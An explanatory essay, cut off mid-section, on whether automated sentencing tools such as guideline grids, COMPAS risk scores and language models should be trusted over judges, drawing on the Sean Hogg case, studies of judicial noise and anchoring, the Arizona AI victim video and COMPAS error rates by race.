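# Should an automated sentencing system be trusted over human judgement when its verdict seems unjust?

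## What is an automated sentencing system, and how does it reach a sentence?

An automated sentencing system is a fixed procedure that converts facts about a crime and the person who committed it into a sentence, or into a range from which a judge chooses one. It may be software or a printed table that a clerk could apply by hand. The most familiar examples are sentencing guidelines, which are published rules that set a recommended or required range of punishment based on listed factors. Governments and courts adopted them largely so that a sentence would depend less on which judge passed it. A rule written in advance will sometimes produce a sentence that the judge, the public or both find unjust, and someone then has to decide whether the rule or the reaction is wrong.

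### The Hogg case

Scotland had a dispute of this kind in 2023. On 3 April Lord Lake, a judge of the High Court in Glasgow, sentenced Sean Hogg, 21, for the rape of a 13-year-old girl in a country park in 2018, when Hogg was 17. Instead of prison, Hogg got 270 hours of unpaid work, with supervision and a place on the sex offenders register for three years, according to *Crown to appeal sentence on man convicted of rape*, a statement from the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service, Scotland's prosecution service. An appeal court quashed the conviction six months after the sentencing, for reasons unconnected with the sentence.

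STV News' *Why has man who raped teenage girl been given community service?* reported the reasons Lord Lake gave in court. An adult over 25 would have received four or five years for the same offence. Hogg was 17 at the time, had never been to prison, and in the judge's view would not be rehabilitated there. The charity Rape Crisis Scotland called the sentence "worryingly lenient". Thomas Ross, a senior criminal barrister, said that in about 20 years in the High Court he had never seen anyone avoid prison for rape. Jamie Greene, the Conservative justice spokesman, blamed a guideline that he said was tying judges' hands.

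The Scottish Sentencing Council's *Sentencing young people* (2022) covers anyone under 25 at the time of the guilty plea or verdict. Based on research on maturity, it says that young people are worse at judging risks and consequences, so they are generally less to blame for the same crime. It makes rehabilitation a primary consideration. A court should impose custody only if no other sentence is appropriate, and any prison term should be shorter than an older person would get.

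About a week after the sentence, the Financial Times columnist Stephen Bush used the case to make a broader point in *The algorithms of justice involve unpalatable trade-offs* (2023). He described sentencing guidelines as perhaps the most common algorithm in public policy, one that turns facts about the crime, the offender and the victim into a set of options for the judge. He thought the evidence for leniency towards young first offenders was good, since prison can teach people crime and people mature some time in their twenties. He also thought that many people had a strong moral intuition, an immediate sense of right and wrong, against leniency when the crime was the rape of a child. Bush did not say whether the evidence or the intuition should take priority, but he wanted governments to debate the weights in public rather than adjust them in private.

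The description fits guidelines in general better than it fits the young people guideline, which contains no numbers. This guideline leaves the full range of sentences open and includes a warning not to judge maturity by age alone. A judge could have sent Hogg to prison for, say, three years and still followed it. So the guideline favoured a community sentence but didn't require one, and Greene's complaint about tied hands is at most partly right.

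It is also unclear how much the guideline changed sentencing. The Scottish Sentencing Council's *Council publishes report on first stage of review* (2025) compared the guideline's first year in force with the five years before. Custody rates fell for offenders over and under 25, with a larger drop among those aged 21 to 24, but the Council could not separate the guideline's effect from those of the pandemic and a presumption against short prison terms. It also found that courts were already sentencing under-25s differently before the guideline. Lord Lake's remark compared Hogg with an older man, and a 17-year-old might well have received less than four or five years under the old practice too.

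The prosecution appealed against the sentence as "unduly lenient", which in Scots law means outside the range that a judge could reasonably have chosen. No court ruled on this because the conviction was quashed first. Scots law requires corroboration, which is evidence from more than one source. The prosecution relied on a doctrine that lets two people's accounts of similar crimes by the same man support each other. Without warning either side's lawyers, the judge told the jury that the girl's distress, which a friend had seen, could also corroborate part of the charge. The jury convicted on this charge alone and did not convict on the other complainer's evidence. The appeal court found the procedure manifestly unfair and added that, without the judge's error, the only possible result was acquittal, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Appeal allowed for directions beyond prior submissions*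 (2023). Prosecutors did not seek a retrial, BBC News reported in *Sean Hogg leaves court after rape conviction quashed*.

In *The case of Sean Hogg*, Ross thought Hogg should never have been sentenced at all, because the fault lay in the trial, which hardly anyone in the public argument had examined. No sentencing system can detect an unsound conviction, because it takes the conviction as given. The Scottish Sentencing Council's *Approved guidelines* still listed the guideline as in force on 31 August 2026.

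### What a sentence is for

The dispute over Hogg was partly about the purpose of punishment, and a system's sentence can't be right or wrong until someone decides what it should achieve. Four aims come up constantly.

Under the principle of desert, an offender should get the punishment warranted by the seriousness of his past crime and his blame for it, whether or not the punishment does any further good.

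Deterrence is the idea that the threat of punishment, and the sight of it carried out, should discourage the offender and other people from committing crimes in the future.

Incapacitation works by physical restraint. A person in prison cannot attack or rob the public outside.

Rehabilitation is meant to change offenders, through treatment, education, work or supervision, so that they are less likely to reoffend when nobody is restraining them.

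These aims often support the same sentence for a dangerous adult with a long record. They conflict for a 17-year-old first offender, where desert may justify years in prison and rehabilitation none. Scottish judges work from an official list of purposes with no order of priority, except that rehabilitation gets higher priority for young people. Most of Hogg's critics were arguing from desert and Lord Lake mostly from rehabilitation, so better data on reoffending would not have resolved their disagreement.

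Desert involves proportionality, which has two parts. Ordinal proportionality means ranking sentences by the seriousness of the crimes, so that worse crimes get heavier sentences and equally bad crimes get equal ones. Cardinal proportionality means that the amount of punishment is right for the crime, such as five years rather than two or ten. Doubling every sentence in a country would preserve ordinal proportionality but may ruin cardinal proportionality. A fixed rule is well suited to keeping the ranking consistent, at least for the factors it counts, but the fact that it is fixed is no evidence that the amounts are right.

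### Four kinds of system

People use "algorithm" for several quite different things in sentencing. They differ in what they need to know and in what they produce.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | Where the weights come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline grid | A few graded facts, such as harm, blame and criminal record | A range of months or years | A commission or council writes them |
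| Risk score | Facts about the person, such as age and past offences | An estimate of how likely the person is to reoffend | Statistics on who reoffended in the past |
| Sentence recommender | Coded facts about the offence and the offender | A punishment, such as a number of months | Its makers write them, or fit them to past sentences |
| Language model | A description of the case in ordinary prose | Text containing a sentence and reasons for it | Nobody sets them for sentencing; they arise from training on a great mass of text |

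Unlike the other systems, a risk score does not produce a sentence. In England and Wales, for example, the Offender Assessment System uses an algorithm to score the risk of reoffending, and judges see the score in pre-sentence reports, according to Plus Magazine. COMPAS, a much-disputed American tool, is also of this type. A judge still has to turn "likely to reoffend" into a sentence such as eighteen months, and the score doesn't measure what the crime deserves. Young people reoffend more often than older people, for instance, so youth raises a risk score. But young people are also less to blame for their crimes, so they deserve shorter sentences. A judge who gives a harsher sentence because of a high score may therefore be punishing an offender for being young.

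A language model only loosely fits the definition of a sentencing system. The user types in the facts and asks for a sentence, and the model generates an answer word by word from patterns in its training text. It has no fixed rule for how much a guilty plea counts. Rewording the same facts can change the sentence it gives, and so can running the same words again, unless the operator has turned off the randomness in its choice of words. The model will also give reasons that may read like a judge's, but they are generated text too and are not guaranteed to describe how it reached the sentence.

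### A grid at work

Scotland now has a sentencing grid for rape, which it lacked when Lord Lake sentenced Hogg. The Scottish Sentencing Council brought in its first rape guideline on 3 March 2026 and a revised version, *Rape* (2026), on 1 September. The court puts the offender's culpability at level A or B and the harm at level 1, 2 or 3. This gives six sentencing ranges, the lowest being 5 to 7 years' custody and the highest 10 to 13 years. Aggravating and mitigating factors can then move the sentence, even out of the range. Using threats to commit the offence points to level A, and reports of Hogg's trial mentioned threats, so a charge like his would now start at 6 to 8 years or higher. The young people guideline would still apply and could pull the sentence below the range. Even so, a judge who chose a community sentence today would have to depart openly from a published range of several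 years' custody and impose none. Lord Lake, who had no grid, gave an estimate for an older man that was at or below the bottom of the lowest range.

US federal courts use a far larger grid, with 43 offence levels down the side and six categories of criminal history across the top. Suppose a man robs a bank, shows a gun to the cashier and later pleads guilty. The federal Guidelines Manual sets out four steps for calculating his offence level.

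| Fact | Change in level | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery (the base level) | 20 | 20 |
| The money belonged to a bank | +2 | 22 |
| He brandished a gun | +5 | 27 |
| He accepted responsibility and pleaded guilty early | −3 | 24 |

His criminal record determines the column. Earlier sentences add points according to their length, and two or three points put him in category II. One previous jail term of a few months would be enough. For level 24 and category II, the table gives a range of 57 to 71 months.

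Changing one fact at a time shows how much each affects the robber's sentence. If he had gone to trial and lost, with no credit for accepting responsibility, he would have stayed at level 27, where the range is 78 to 97 months. Admitting guilt therefore lowers his minimum by 21 months. If he had pleaded guilty but carried no gun, he would have been at level 19, where the range is 33 to 41 months. Showing the gun therefore adds five levels and raises his minimum by 24 months. The same five-level increase adds more time higher up the table because the ranges widen as the levels rise. Moving from level 29 to level 34 in the same column adds 71 months to the minimum.

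The arithmetic is mechanical, but some of the inputs require judgement. A judge must still decide whether the robber brandished the gun, which under the manual includes making its presence known in order to intimidate, and whether his remorse counts as accepting responsibility. The calculation leaves out other facts, such as motive. Other things being equal, a man who robbed the bank to pay a ransom and a man who robbed it to buy a boat both come out at level 24. A judge who thinks they deserve different sentences has to make that distinction without help from the calculation.

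### Who sets the weights

A commission set the numbers in the federal sentencing guidelines. Software can also apply numbers set in advance, as the legal scholars Mirko Bagaric and Gabrielle Wolf proposed in *Sentencing by Computer* (2018). Under their scheme, each aggravating and mitigating factor has a fixed weight, which the computer applies to the case. They criticize the existing sentencing grids, which they count among the main causes of mass imprisonment in the United States, where the imprisonment rate is more than five times the average of other developed nations. They put much of the blame on tough-on-crime politics. A computer using the same harsh numbers would therefore not fix the problems they describe.

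Suppose that under such a scheme an offence carries 40 months, a previous conviction adds 20 per cent, and a guilty plea takes off 25 per cent. If the program applies the percentages one after another, the sentence is 40 × 1.2 × 0.75, or 36 months. If it first adds them together, for a net reduction of 5 per cent, the sentence is 38 months. Neither method is a mistake, so somebody has to choose between them. Because the chosen rule is written down, an offender's lawyer can find it and challenge it.

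In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began trying out software that recommends sentences for drug possession and rape. The software was trained on earlier cases. To build this kind of system, developers collect past cases, code the facts of each one (such as the amount of drugs and the offender's age and record) and pair them with the sentence the judge passed. The program then searches for the weights that best reproduce those sentences, instead of using weights chosen by a person, and applies them to the next defendant. The Malaysian magistrate sees the recommendation and may depart from it.

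An unjust-looking result could therefore mean different things in the two kinds of system. With hand-written weights, it means that someone chose a bad number or left out a fact that matters. A trained recommender estimates what judges in that place would probably have given, not what the offender deserves. If they have been too harsh on small-time drug users for years, a program that predicts them perfectly will be too harsh as well. But its answer draws on many judges, so one judge's shock at it may show only that he sentences differently from his colleagues.

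### How much the answer binds

How a system reaches a sentence does not determine what a judge may do with that sentence. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* notes that debates about judicial discretion have traditionally weighed statutory principles, numerical guidelines and mandatory sentences against each other. When a judge thinks the system's sentence is wrong, the important question is how free she is to impose a different one.

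If a system's recommendation is advisory, the judge receives it, and may have to consider it, but can set it aside. The Malaysian tool is advisory, and the American federal guidelines have been since a Supreme Court ruling in 2005, although judges must still calculate the recommended range.

A judge must follow a presumption unless she can justify departing from it. Courts in England and Wales, for example, must follow sentencing guidelines unless the interests of justice require otherwise (The Secret Barrister, 2025, *We need to talk about the Sentencing Council*). The rule in Scotland is looser, requiring a court to have regard to the guideline and to state its reasons if it does not follow it.

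A binding result removes the judge's choice, and the armed bank robber can face one too. A separate federal statute requires at least seven years for brandishing a firearm during a violent crime, on top of the sentence for the robbery. If the prosecutor charges that offense, the guideline drops its five-level increase for the gun to avoid counting it twice, and the total is at least 117 months if the judge stays within the guideline range for the robbery. Without that charge, the range for the same conduct starts at 57 months. A judge who thinks seven extra years is excessive generally cannot impose less.

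A sentencing tool's formal authority is an imperfect guide to its influence. In the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Donohue discusses the federal guidelines under the heading of the machine as "master" and risk tools under the machine as "manipulator". He worries that risk tools cause anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their later estimates towards it. Judges who are free to ignore a score may still pass a longer sentence because they have seen it.

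## How reliable is a judge's sense of the right sentence?

A judge deciding whether to set aside a system's recommendation usually compares it with her own sense of what the case deserves. If that sense is consistent and accurate, her disagreement is good evidence that the system is wrong. Her disagreement is much weaker evidence if she finds the recommended sentence too harsh and another judge would find it too lenient.

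### Frankel's complaint

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, thought American judges had far too much freedom in sentencing. In *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973), he described a system in which Congress set high maximum terms and let a single judge choose almost any sentence below them. The judge did not have to give reasons, and higher courts rarely reviewed the choice. Frankel called these powers "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that claims to live by the rule of law.

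One of Frankel's stories concerns a colleague, "Judge X", who had read a defendant's file and tentatively settled on four years. In court the defendant exercised his right to speak and read out a long attack on the judge and the trial. Judge X then gave him five years. The crime had not changed, so the extra year was for the speech. In another of Frankel's examples, two men with no criminal record cashed counterfeit cheques, one for $58.40 and the other for $35.20. The first got 15 years and the second got 30 days.

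Frankel wanted a permanent commission to write sentencing rules, and a checklist for judges to grade the relevant factors, with numbers where possible. He also suggested using computers as an aid to orderly thought. But his evidence was mostly anecdote. Real cases are never identical, so a defender of the old system could always reply that the man with the $58.40 cheque must have been worse in some way the story leaves out.

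Nearly fifty years later, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein took up Frankel's complaint in *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, and bias as error that runs in one direction. A court with no bias can still do a lot of injustice. If two people commit the same crime and each deserves six years, but one gets nine and the other gets three, both sentences are wrong even though their average is right.

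In the book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept a role for intuition, but they want people to consult it only after assessing the parts of a case separately, because an early impression influences every later judgement. They also look favourably on rules and algorithms, mainly for their consistency.

### The same file for every judge

Giving many judges the same case avoids the objection that no two cases are alike. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) did this with 50 federal judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont, who each read the same background reports on 20 offenders and wrote down a sentence for each. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison at all. Sentences ranged from one to ten years for a heroin dealer, and from five to 18 years for a bank robber. In an extortion case, they ranged from three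 years with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency that published the report, described the disparity as substantial both in the decision to imprison and in the length of the term.

A larger survey followed in 1981, when Kevin Clancy and colleagues put 16 hypothetical cases to 208 federal judges. The judges agreed unanimously on prison in only three cases. In one fraud case the average term was 8.5 years and the longest was life. In another case the average was 1.1 years, and at least one judge chose 15 years.

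One unusual judge can produce extremes like these, so the typical spread matters more. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein calculated from the survey that the average sentence across all the cases was seven years, and that judges' sentences for the same case had a standard deviation of 3.4 years. If the sentences for a case form a bell curve, about two thirds of them fall within 3.4 years of their average, and two judges picked at random would differ by about 3.8 years on average, which is more than half the average sentence.

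Some judges are tougher than others, and *Noise* calls this level noise. Judges also disagree about which cases are worse, and the book calls this pattern noise. Suppose one judge gives a robber eight years and a fraudster four, and her colleague does the reverse. Both average six years, so neither is tougher, yet each would think the other's sentences badly wrong. In the 1981 survey, each kind of noise had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years. Variances add, so the combined standard deviation was about 3.4 years, the square root of 2.4² + 2.4². Roughly half of the variance therefore came from general harshness or leniency and half from judges ranking the cases differently.

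If a chief judge told the harshest colleagues to shorten their sentences a little and the most lenient to lengthen theirs, and everyone complied perfectly, the spread would fall only from 3.4 years to 2.4. The remaining spread comes from disagreements about particular cases, which judges may not know about because they rarely see a colleague sentence the same person. Some of it may also come from a judge's mood that day. Each judge saw each case only once, so the survey can't separate lasting disagreements from the effects of mood.

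The 3.4-year gap may not apply directly to a modern court. The judges had no sentencing guidelines, and they were reading summaries, with no defendant in front of them and nobody going to prison as a result. Federal prisoners in 1981 could also get parole long before the end of their terms, so a gap of 3.4 years between sentences usually meant a smaller gap in time served.

Another objection is that some of the spread in sentences may not be error. A judge who believes in rehabilitation will reasonably sentence a young burglar differently from one who believes offenders should get the punishment they deserve. But that difference is harder to justify to the burglar, whose sentence depends on which judge happens to hear the case.

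Studies of real sentences have also found large differences between judges. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Jesper Ryberg, mentions a four-year study in Nebraska in which one judge gave drug offenders sentences twice as long as a colleague's in similar cases, and comparable findings from Massachusetts and California. TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations*, an analysis of hundreds of thousands of federal records, found large differences even under the federal guidelines. Such studies generally compare each judge's average or typical sentence. If a court assigns cases at random, those figures should be about the same, so a persistent gap shows that one judge is harsher. But two judges can disagree about every case and still have the same average, so these comparisons miss pattern noise almost completely and probably understate the problem.

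### Dice, lunch and lost sleep

The same-file studies show that judges differ, but not why. Other researchers have looked for influences on sentencing that nobody would defend, and their results are better known but generally less reliable.

The best evidence concerns anchoring on a number already seen. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack reported a set of experiments with German legal professionals. In one, participants read a file about a shoplifter and then threw a pair of dice to determine the prosecutor's demand in months. The researchers had loaded the dice to total either three or nine. Participants said whether they thought the demand was too high or too low, then gave their own sentence. Although they all knew the demand came from dice, those who had thrown a three gave 5.3 months on average, and those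 who had thrown a nine gave 7.8.

So a six-month difference in a meaningless number changed the sentence by two and a half months. Experience did not protect people against the effect. In a further experiment, participants found it easier to think of incriminating arguments after a high number, which suggests how the effect works. If so, a judge influenced by an anchor would not notice anything odd, because she would have good reasons from the file for a longer sentence, even though they were a lopsided selection.

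The samples were small, and a sentence given on a questionnaire has no real consequences. Still, other researchers have found anchoring in many experiments on legal decisions, with judges as well as students, so the effect is probably real, though its size in a courtroom is uncertain. Anchoring is also not a simple argument for automation, because the sentencing system's own number could well be the anchor.

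The parole study is better known. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who headed parole boards. The judges took two food breaks a day, which split the day into three sessions. At the start of a session they granted about 65 per cent of requests. The rate then sank almost to zero by the end of the session, and went back to about 65 per cent after the break. The popular version of this finding is that justice depends on what the judge had for breakfast. (The decisions were about release from prison, not sentencing, but they call for a similar kind of judgement.)

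The inference works only if the order of cases has nothing to do with their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, who replied in the same journal that year, found that the two were related. The boards tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before taking a break, and within each prison the ones without a lawyer usually went last. Prisoners without a lawyer were also much less likely to succeed. A board could therefore refuse more requests towards lunchtime even if hunger had no effect. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation.

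Andreas Glöckner (2016) raised a different problem. Granting parole took longer than refusing it, about 7.4 minutes against 5.2. If a judge can tell roughly from the file how long a case will take, and avoids starting a long one just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be quick ones, and therefore mostly refusals, even if she decides every case on its merits. Glöckner simulated judges who worked this way, without hunger or fatigue, and reproduced a good part of the decline. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect, though there could still be a smaller one. The fall from 65 per cent to nearly nothing is therefore not a believable measure of how hunger affects a judge.

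The claim that tired judges sentence more harshly has held up less well. Kyoungmin Cho, Christopher Barnes and Cristiano Guanara reported in *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers* (2017) that US federal judges gave sentences about 5 per cent longer on the Monday after the clocks go forward, when most people have lost some sleep. The legal scholar Holger Spamann reanalysed the data in 2018 and found that the result was statistically significant only because of a particular transformation of the numbers and some restrictions on the sample, neither of which he thought sound. The result also covered only the length of prison terms, and judges were less likely to send people to prison at all on those Mondays. With better methods, he found no significant effect in the original years, 1992 to 2003. From 2004 to 2016, sentences on those Mondays were shorter on average.

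In 2022, Spamann similarly reanalysed a claim that American immigration judges grant asylum less often on hot days. Correcting coding and data errors reduced the estimated effect by two thirds, and extending the sample to three decades reversed its sign.

Some findings of this type have not been discredited. Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan (2018) reported that juvenile court judges in one American state gave longer sentences in the week after a prominent local college football team unexpectedly lost. Similar claims have a poor record, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this one. Researchers who test weather, meals, clocks and sport against large court databases will find some striking correlations by chance, and those are the ones people hear about. The case against judges' intuition doesn't depend on these correlations, because the strongest evidence is still that judges given the same case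 file choose very different sentences.

### The Arizona video

In 2025, an Arizona judge said aloud what had moved him at a sentencing hearing. A jury had convicted Gabriel Horcasitas of manslaughter for shooting and killing Christopher Pelkey, who was unarmed, in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. At the hearing on 1 May, after relatives and friends had spoken about their loss, Pelkey's sister Stacey Wales played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother addressed the court. The likeness introduced itself as an AI recreation and spoke words Wales had written, including a message of forgiveness to Horcasitas.

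Judge Todd Lang said "I loved that AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026), which quotes the later ruling at length. He said that the forgiveness felt genuine to him, and that he had not heard Pelkey asking for the maximum. He then imposed 10.5 years. The defence had asked for seven and the prosecution for nine (or nine and a half, as WOKV reported at the time). Lang's sentence was the presumptive, or standard, term for the offence, and also the maximum available because the prosecution had alleged no aggravating factors.

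On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but threw out his sentence. A sentencing judge may hear information that a trial jury may not, but it must still meet a minimum standard of reliability, and the court held that the video did not, according to ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*. The court found the real footage of Pelkey acceptable, but the generated part showed him expressing thoughts that his sister had imagined for him. The court thought this blurred the difference between what the family believed he would have said and what he actually thought. Horcasitas's lawyer had not objected at the hearing, so the court could step in only if it found what the law calls fundamental error, which it did. Prosecutors are appealing to the state Supreme Court, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026).

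It is unclear whether the touching video added a year and a half to the man's sentence. In Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, Jason Lamm, the defence lawyer at the hearing, said he believes it lengthened the term. The appeals court wrote that "there is no question it played a role", but conceded that the record did not show precisely how. Prosecutors had argued that Lang did not weigh the video at all, and he never said from the bench that it had affected the sentence, CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reported.

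One case can't show whether the video changed the sentence, because nobody saw Lang sentence Horcasitas without it. Lang had also heard the trial evidence, nine people describing their grief, and a statement that Pelkey himself had written. He may have meant to give the standard term all along. The video's message of forgiveness favoured leniency, but perhaps the video also made Pelkey so vivid that his death seemed worse, and this outweighed the forgiveness. Or perhaps the video pleased Lang without affecting the sentence. All of these explanations are consistent with a sentence of 10.5 years. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give the same file to many judges, show the video to a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' average sentences.

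The appeals court had to decide only whether the hearing was fair, and a hearing can be unfair even if the sentence would have been the same.

Some lawyers think the worry is overdone. The law professor Jules Epstein told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that people should assume an experienced judge can separate the emotion in such a video from its message, though a jury would be a different matter. The evidence on judges is not encouraging. *Heart Versus Head* (2015), by Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie, describes experiments with more than 1,800 judges. The judges read versions of a case in which the law was the same but one of the parties was more or less likeable, and they tended to favour the people they could sympathize with. None of the experiments involved an AI video of a dead man, and the video in this case may have had no influence, but the results suggest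 that experience alone doesn't reliably stop sympathy from affecting a judge's decision.

### Bias, noise and total error

Suppose, then, that judges are noisy and that a sentencing system is perfectly consistent but may be consistently wrong. *Noise* borrows a standard formula from statistics for weighing one fault against the other:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The left-hand side is the average squared difference between each sentence and the correct one. Bias is the average difference before squaring, and noise is the standard deviation of the sentences around their own average. The formula holds because each sentence's error is the bias plus that sentence's deviation from the average. Squaring this sum gives bias², deviation², and a cross term of twice the bias times the deviation. The cross term averages zero because deviations above and below the average cancel out, leaving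 bias² plus the average squared deviation, which is noise².

Take judges with no bias and the spread of the 1981 survey, and set them against two imaginary systems.

| Who sentences | Bias (years) | Noise (years) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, right on average | 0 | 3.4 | 11.6 |
| Consistent system, 2 years too harsh | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Consistent system, 4 years too harsh | 4 | 0 | 16 |

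By this measure, the system that is always two years too harsh does much better than judges who are right on average, and the one that is always four years too harsh does worse. The break-even point is a surprisingly large bias of 3.4 years, which means the spread in the judges' sentences does as much damage as making every sentence 3.4 years too harsh.

If developers train a system on the judges' own past sentences and it reproduces their average exactly, it has the same bias as the judges but none of their noise, so its mean squared error is 11.6 lower than theirs, whatever the bias is. A court can also reduce noise without a system by having three judges sentence independently and taking the average. The squared noise then falls to a third, from 11.6 to about 3.9. That is slightly better than the system that is two years too harsh, but it takes three times as many judges.

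Squaring the errors is open to question because it treats one error of four years as being as bad as sixteen errors of one year, which is a moral assumption. Ryberg, by contrast, argues that when the average sentence is too severe, bunching judges more tightly around it is not obviously an improvement, because some offenders get less than they would have and others get more. Suppose the correct sentence is three years, and half the judges give four and the other half eight. Offenders then get an average of three undeserved years. If every judge gives six, that average stays the same, but the mean squared error falls from 13 to 9. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether each further year of undeserved prison is worse than the one before it. Ryberg notes that somebody might suggest this. It seems plausible for long sentences, but it needs an argument independent of the formula.

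The formula also gives a sentence two years too long the same score as one two years too short. Many people think punishing too much is worse than punishing too little. By their standard, the two harsh systems in the table should score worse than they do, and judges who err equally in both directions should have their lenient errors count for less.

All of this assumes that a correct sentence exists, which some philosophers and lawyers dispute. The assumption matters much more for the bias half of the formula than for the noise half. Researchers can measure noise by giving many judges the same file and looking at how much their sentences vary, but to measure bias they would have to know the correct sentence. The 3.4 in the table therefore comes from a survey, while the zero beside it is only assumed. The judges of 1981 may have been too harsh or too lenient on average, and their answers could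 not show which.

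## How can a sentencing system go wrong?

A sentence that looks unjust may come from an error in one person's paperwork or from a fault that affects everyone the system has sentenced. A judge can find the paperwork error by reading the file carefully, but she is unlikely to notice the wider fault, which shows up only when someone compares many people's records.

### A wrong entry

Florencio Rosales-Mireles pleaded guilty to re-entering the United States illegally. A probation officer counted an old assault conviction twice when calculating his federal guideline range. The error put him in a higher criminal history category, with a range of 77 to 96 months instead of 70 to 87. The judge sentenced him to 78 months, and nobody noticed the mistake until the appeal. In *Rosales-Mireles v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that appeal courts should ordinarily correct such errors even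 if the defence did not object at sentencing.

A term of 78 months falls inside both ranges, so the sentence itself didn't look wrong. The judge could have caught the error by checking the list of convictions, but not by considering whether 78 months felt right. Judges differ by years over the same file, so they won't notice a seven-month error by intuition, though they might notice a fifteen-year one.

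Anyone who finds a wrong entry in a federal grid calculation can redo the sum, but checking is harder if the formula is secret. COMPAS, a risk score made by the American company Northpointe (now called equivant), turns the answers to a long questionnaire into a number from 1 to 10. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, whom a New York parole board refused to release in 2016 after COMPAS had rated him high risk. He found that one of the inputs was wrong. But Northpointe treats the weight it gives each input as a trade secret, so he couldn't show how much the error mattered, and he failed to persuade anyone to correct it. He got parole the following year anyway.

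The secrecy also makes odd scores hard to interpret. Some people in Florida's COMPAS records have serious criminal histories and surprisingly low scores. Outsiders can't tell whether somebody mistyped an answer, the software miscalculated, or the formula really does give that result.

### A missing fact

Sometimes all the information entered is correct, but the system doesn't account for a fact that matters. *Chapman v. United States* (1991) involved men who had sold 1,000 doses of LSD on blotter paper. The drug weighed about 50 milligrams, but the drug and paper together weighed 5.7 grams. A federal statute set a minimum sentence of five years for more than one gram of a "mixture or substance" containing LSD, and the Supreme Court held that this weight included the paper.

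The guidelines measured LSD in the same way at the time, so the sentencing range for a first offender with 100 doses depended on what the dealer had put the drug on.

| Carrier | Weight of 100 doses | Guideline range |
|---|---|---|
| None (pure LSD) | 5 milligrams | 10 to 16 months |
| Gelatin capsules | 225 milligrams | 27 to 33 months |
| Blotter paper | 1.4 grams | 63 to 78 months |
| Sugar cubes | 227 grams | 188 to 235 months |

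The calculation left out the number of doses, which most people would think matters more than the weight of the sugar. A judge could notice this from one file. Her objection is unusually good evidence because she can name the missing fact and others can check that the rule leaves it out.

Not every omission from the rules is a mistake. The federal guidelines exclude race and sex on purpose. If a judge thinks a defendant's respectable family should count, the rules may have a gap, or they may be meant to stop judges from weighing such things.

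A user can give a language model any fact about a case, but the model may give that fact no weight. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that used short invented cases and covered about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced the legal rule against justice in the particular case, but the models mostly did not. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking them for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference, but they became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own.

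In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not, while the judges were swayed by sympathy. Whether this is a fault in the model depends on why the defendant is sympathetic. The model was right to ignore a pleasant manner, but it would be wrong to ignore that he acted under threat, because that affects how much he is to blame.

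### A correct answer to another question

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge, James Babler, sentenced Paul Zilly for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor and the defence had agreed on a year in the county jail. Babler saw Zilly's high COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that Tim Brennan, who had created COMPAS, testified at a later hearing that he had not designed it for sentencing. Babler cut the term to 18 months and said that he would probably have given that without the scores.

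Zilly's scores may have been accurate about his risk, but they didn't measure what punishment he deserved for taking a lawnmower. A judge who knows what the scores measure can notice this kind of error from one file, without special insight into the case. Wisconsin's Supreme Court later allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the reports carry written warnings about the scores' limits.

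Risk is arguably the right thing to measure if prison is mainly for incapacitation, but the score is still a poor fit for that purpose. The general score covers arrests for any new crime, even driving with an expired licence. It also doesn't estimate how much another six months in prison would lower the risk, which a judge who wanted to protect the public would need to know.

### COMPAS and race

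Angwin and colleagues obtained the COMPAS scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Of the people COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend, 61 per cent were arrested again, but only 20 per cent of those it marked as likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so.

The software made mistakes at about the same overall rate for black and white defendants, but the mistakes were of different kinds. Angwin and colleagues counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and got these error rates:

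| Error | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The COMPAS questionnaire leaves out race but covers things that may correlate with it in the United States, such as whether a parent has been in prison. After adjusting for criminal history, later reoffending, age and sex, the reporters found that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a score predicting a new crime of any kind, and 77 per cent more likely to get one predicting a violent crime.

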